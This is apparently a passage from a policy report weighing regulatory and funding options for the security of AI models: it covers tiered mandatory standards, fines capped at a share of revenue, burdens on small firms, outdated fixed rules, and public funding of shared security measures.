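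| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Security approval for sales to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements. The researchers could not establish which existing system produces the best security, because little information about security performance is public. They recommend choosing an option according to the expected harm. Mandatory standards may be worth the burden if a stolen or sabotaged model could cause a catastrophe, but a lower estimate of the danger favours a lighter option.

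The mandatory option would place developers in three tiers according to how much computing power they use to train a model. Those in the top tier would have to defend against foreign states and undergo regular audits and attacks by government testers. In the researchers' example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, though total fines could be capped at 2% of annual revenue.

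Under this cap, a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $200 million, which it would reach after 38 days. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could owe at most $400,000, even if its model were just as dangerous. If adequate security cost $1 million, the start-up would save money by paying the fine. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment would then matter more than the fine.

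### The burden on smaller firms

Critics argue that security rules favour large companies. If an audit, a security plan and specialist staff together cost $500,000 a year, a company with $10 million in annual revenue spends 5% of it on them, while a company with $10 billion spends 0.005%. The larger company may welcome a rule that keeps new competitors out.

Mitch and colleagues found some support for this concern. Many small companies, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, describe the rules for US defence contractors as a significant barrier, and some give up defence work. Small healthcare providers have struggled to complete the required risk assessments because they lack expertise. The EU acknowledged the same problem in AI in its July amendment. It attributed a burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, and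 it extended some of the help for small companies to slightly larger ones.

The amendment also weakens companies' duty to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. This saves small firms money, but they are often the firms that most need the expertise to judge a mitigation.

Regulators can reduce the burden by setting lighter rules for lower risks or by providing templates, training and free advice. Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, because the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do, not on the size of its developer. A small developer of a dangerous model may need more help paying for security rather than a lower standard.

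### Rules that outlast their methods

Fixed rules can also become outdated. A 2020 review found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants no longer considered it relevant. A law that in early 2025 required the best-known defences against prompt injection might have made companies pay for measures that adaptive attacks defeated later that year. Tiers based on training computation will also miss some of the models they should cover if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

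One solution is to specify the result and let companies choose the method. For example, a rule could require a developer to prevent foreign states from copying its model weights, without naming particular hardware. Laws that refer to "the state of the art" have a similar advantage, because the standard changes as researchers discover better defences or break old ones.

Under flexible rules, a company may not know whether it complies until a regulator or court examines its choices, and the regulator needs experts who can judge each plan. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules were easier to understand and follow, but other interviewees found them too rigid. A mixed approach may work best, in which regulators specify long-established measures such as multi-factor authentication in detail, and set only the required result where methods change every few months.

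### Paying for security with public money

Governments can also pay for some mitigations. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially", and experts ranked partnerships between government and industry sixth in importance. The paper discloses that Irregular could gain from such partnerships, but this does not affect whether the economic argument is sound.

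In the first example, a grant of just over $40,000 would produce $200,000 of protection for other people. But the government may not know which firms need the grant. If half the recipients would have bought the mitigation anyway, each additional purchase would cost taxpayers about $80,000, which is still less than the benefit to others. Critics can object that profitable companies should pay for the risks they create. A mandatory standard would put the cost on the developer and its customers instead.

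Public funding is easier to justify when many organisations can use the result. Suppose a realistic test of mail assistants costs $1 million to develop and would save each of 50 companies $50,000. No company would pay for it alone, but together they would save $2.5 million. The companies could share the cost, but each would have a reason to let the others pay.

Governments can also provide help that companies cannot easily buy. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to threat intelligence, government penetration testers and staff vetting. Government vetting would be most useful to developers aiming for the strictest security levels. Even if a government paid for the screening, the developer would still lose time while new researchers waited for clearance.
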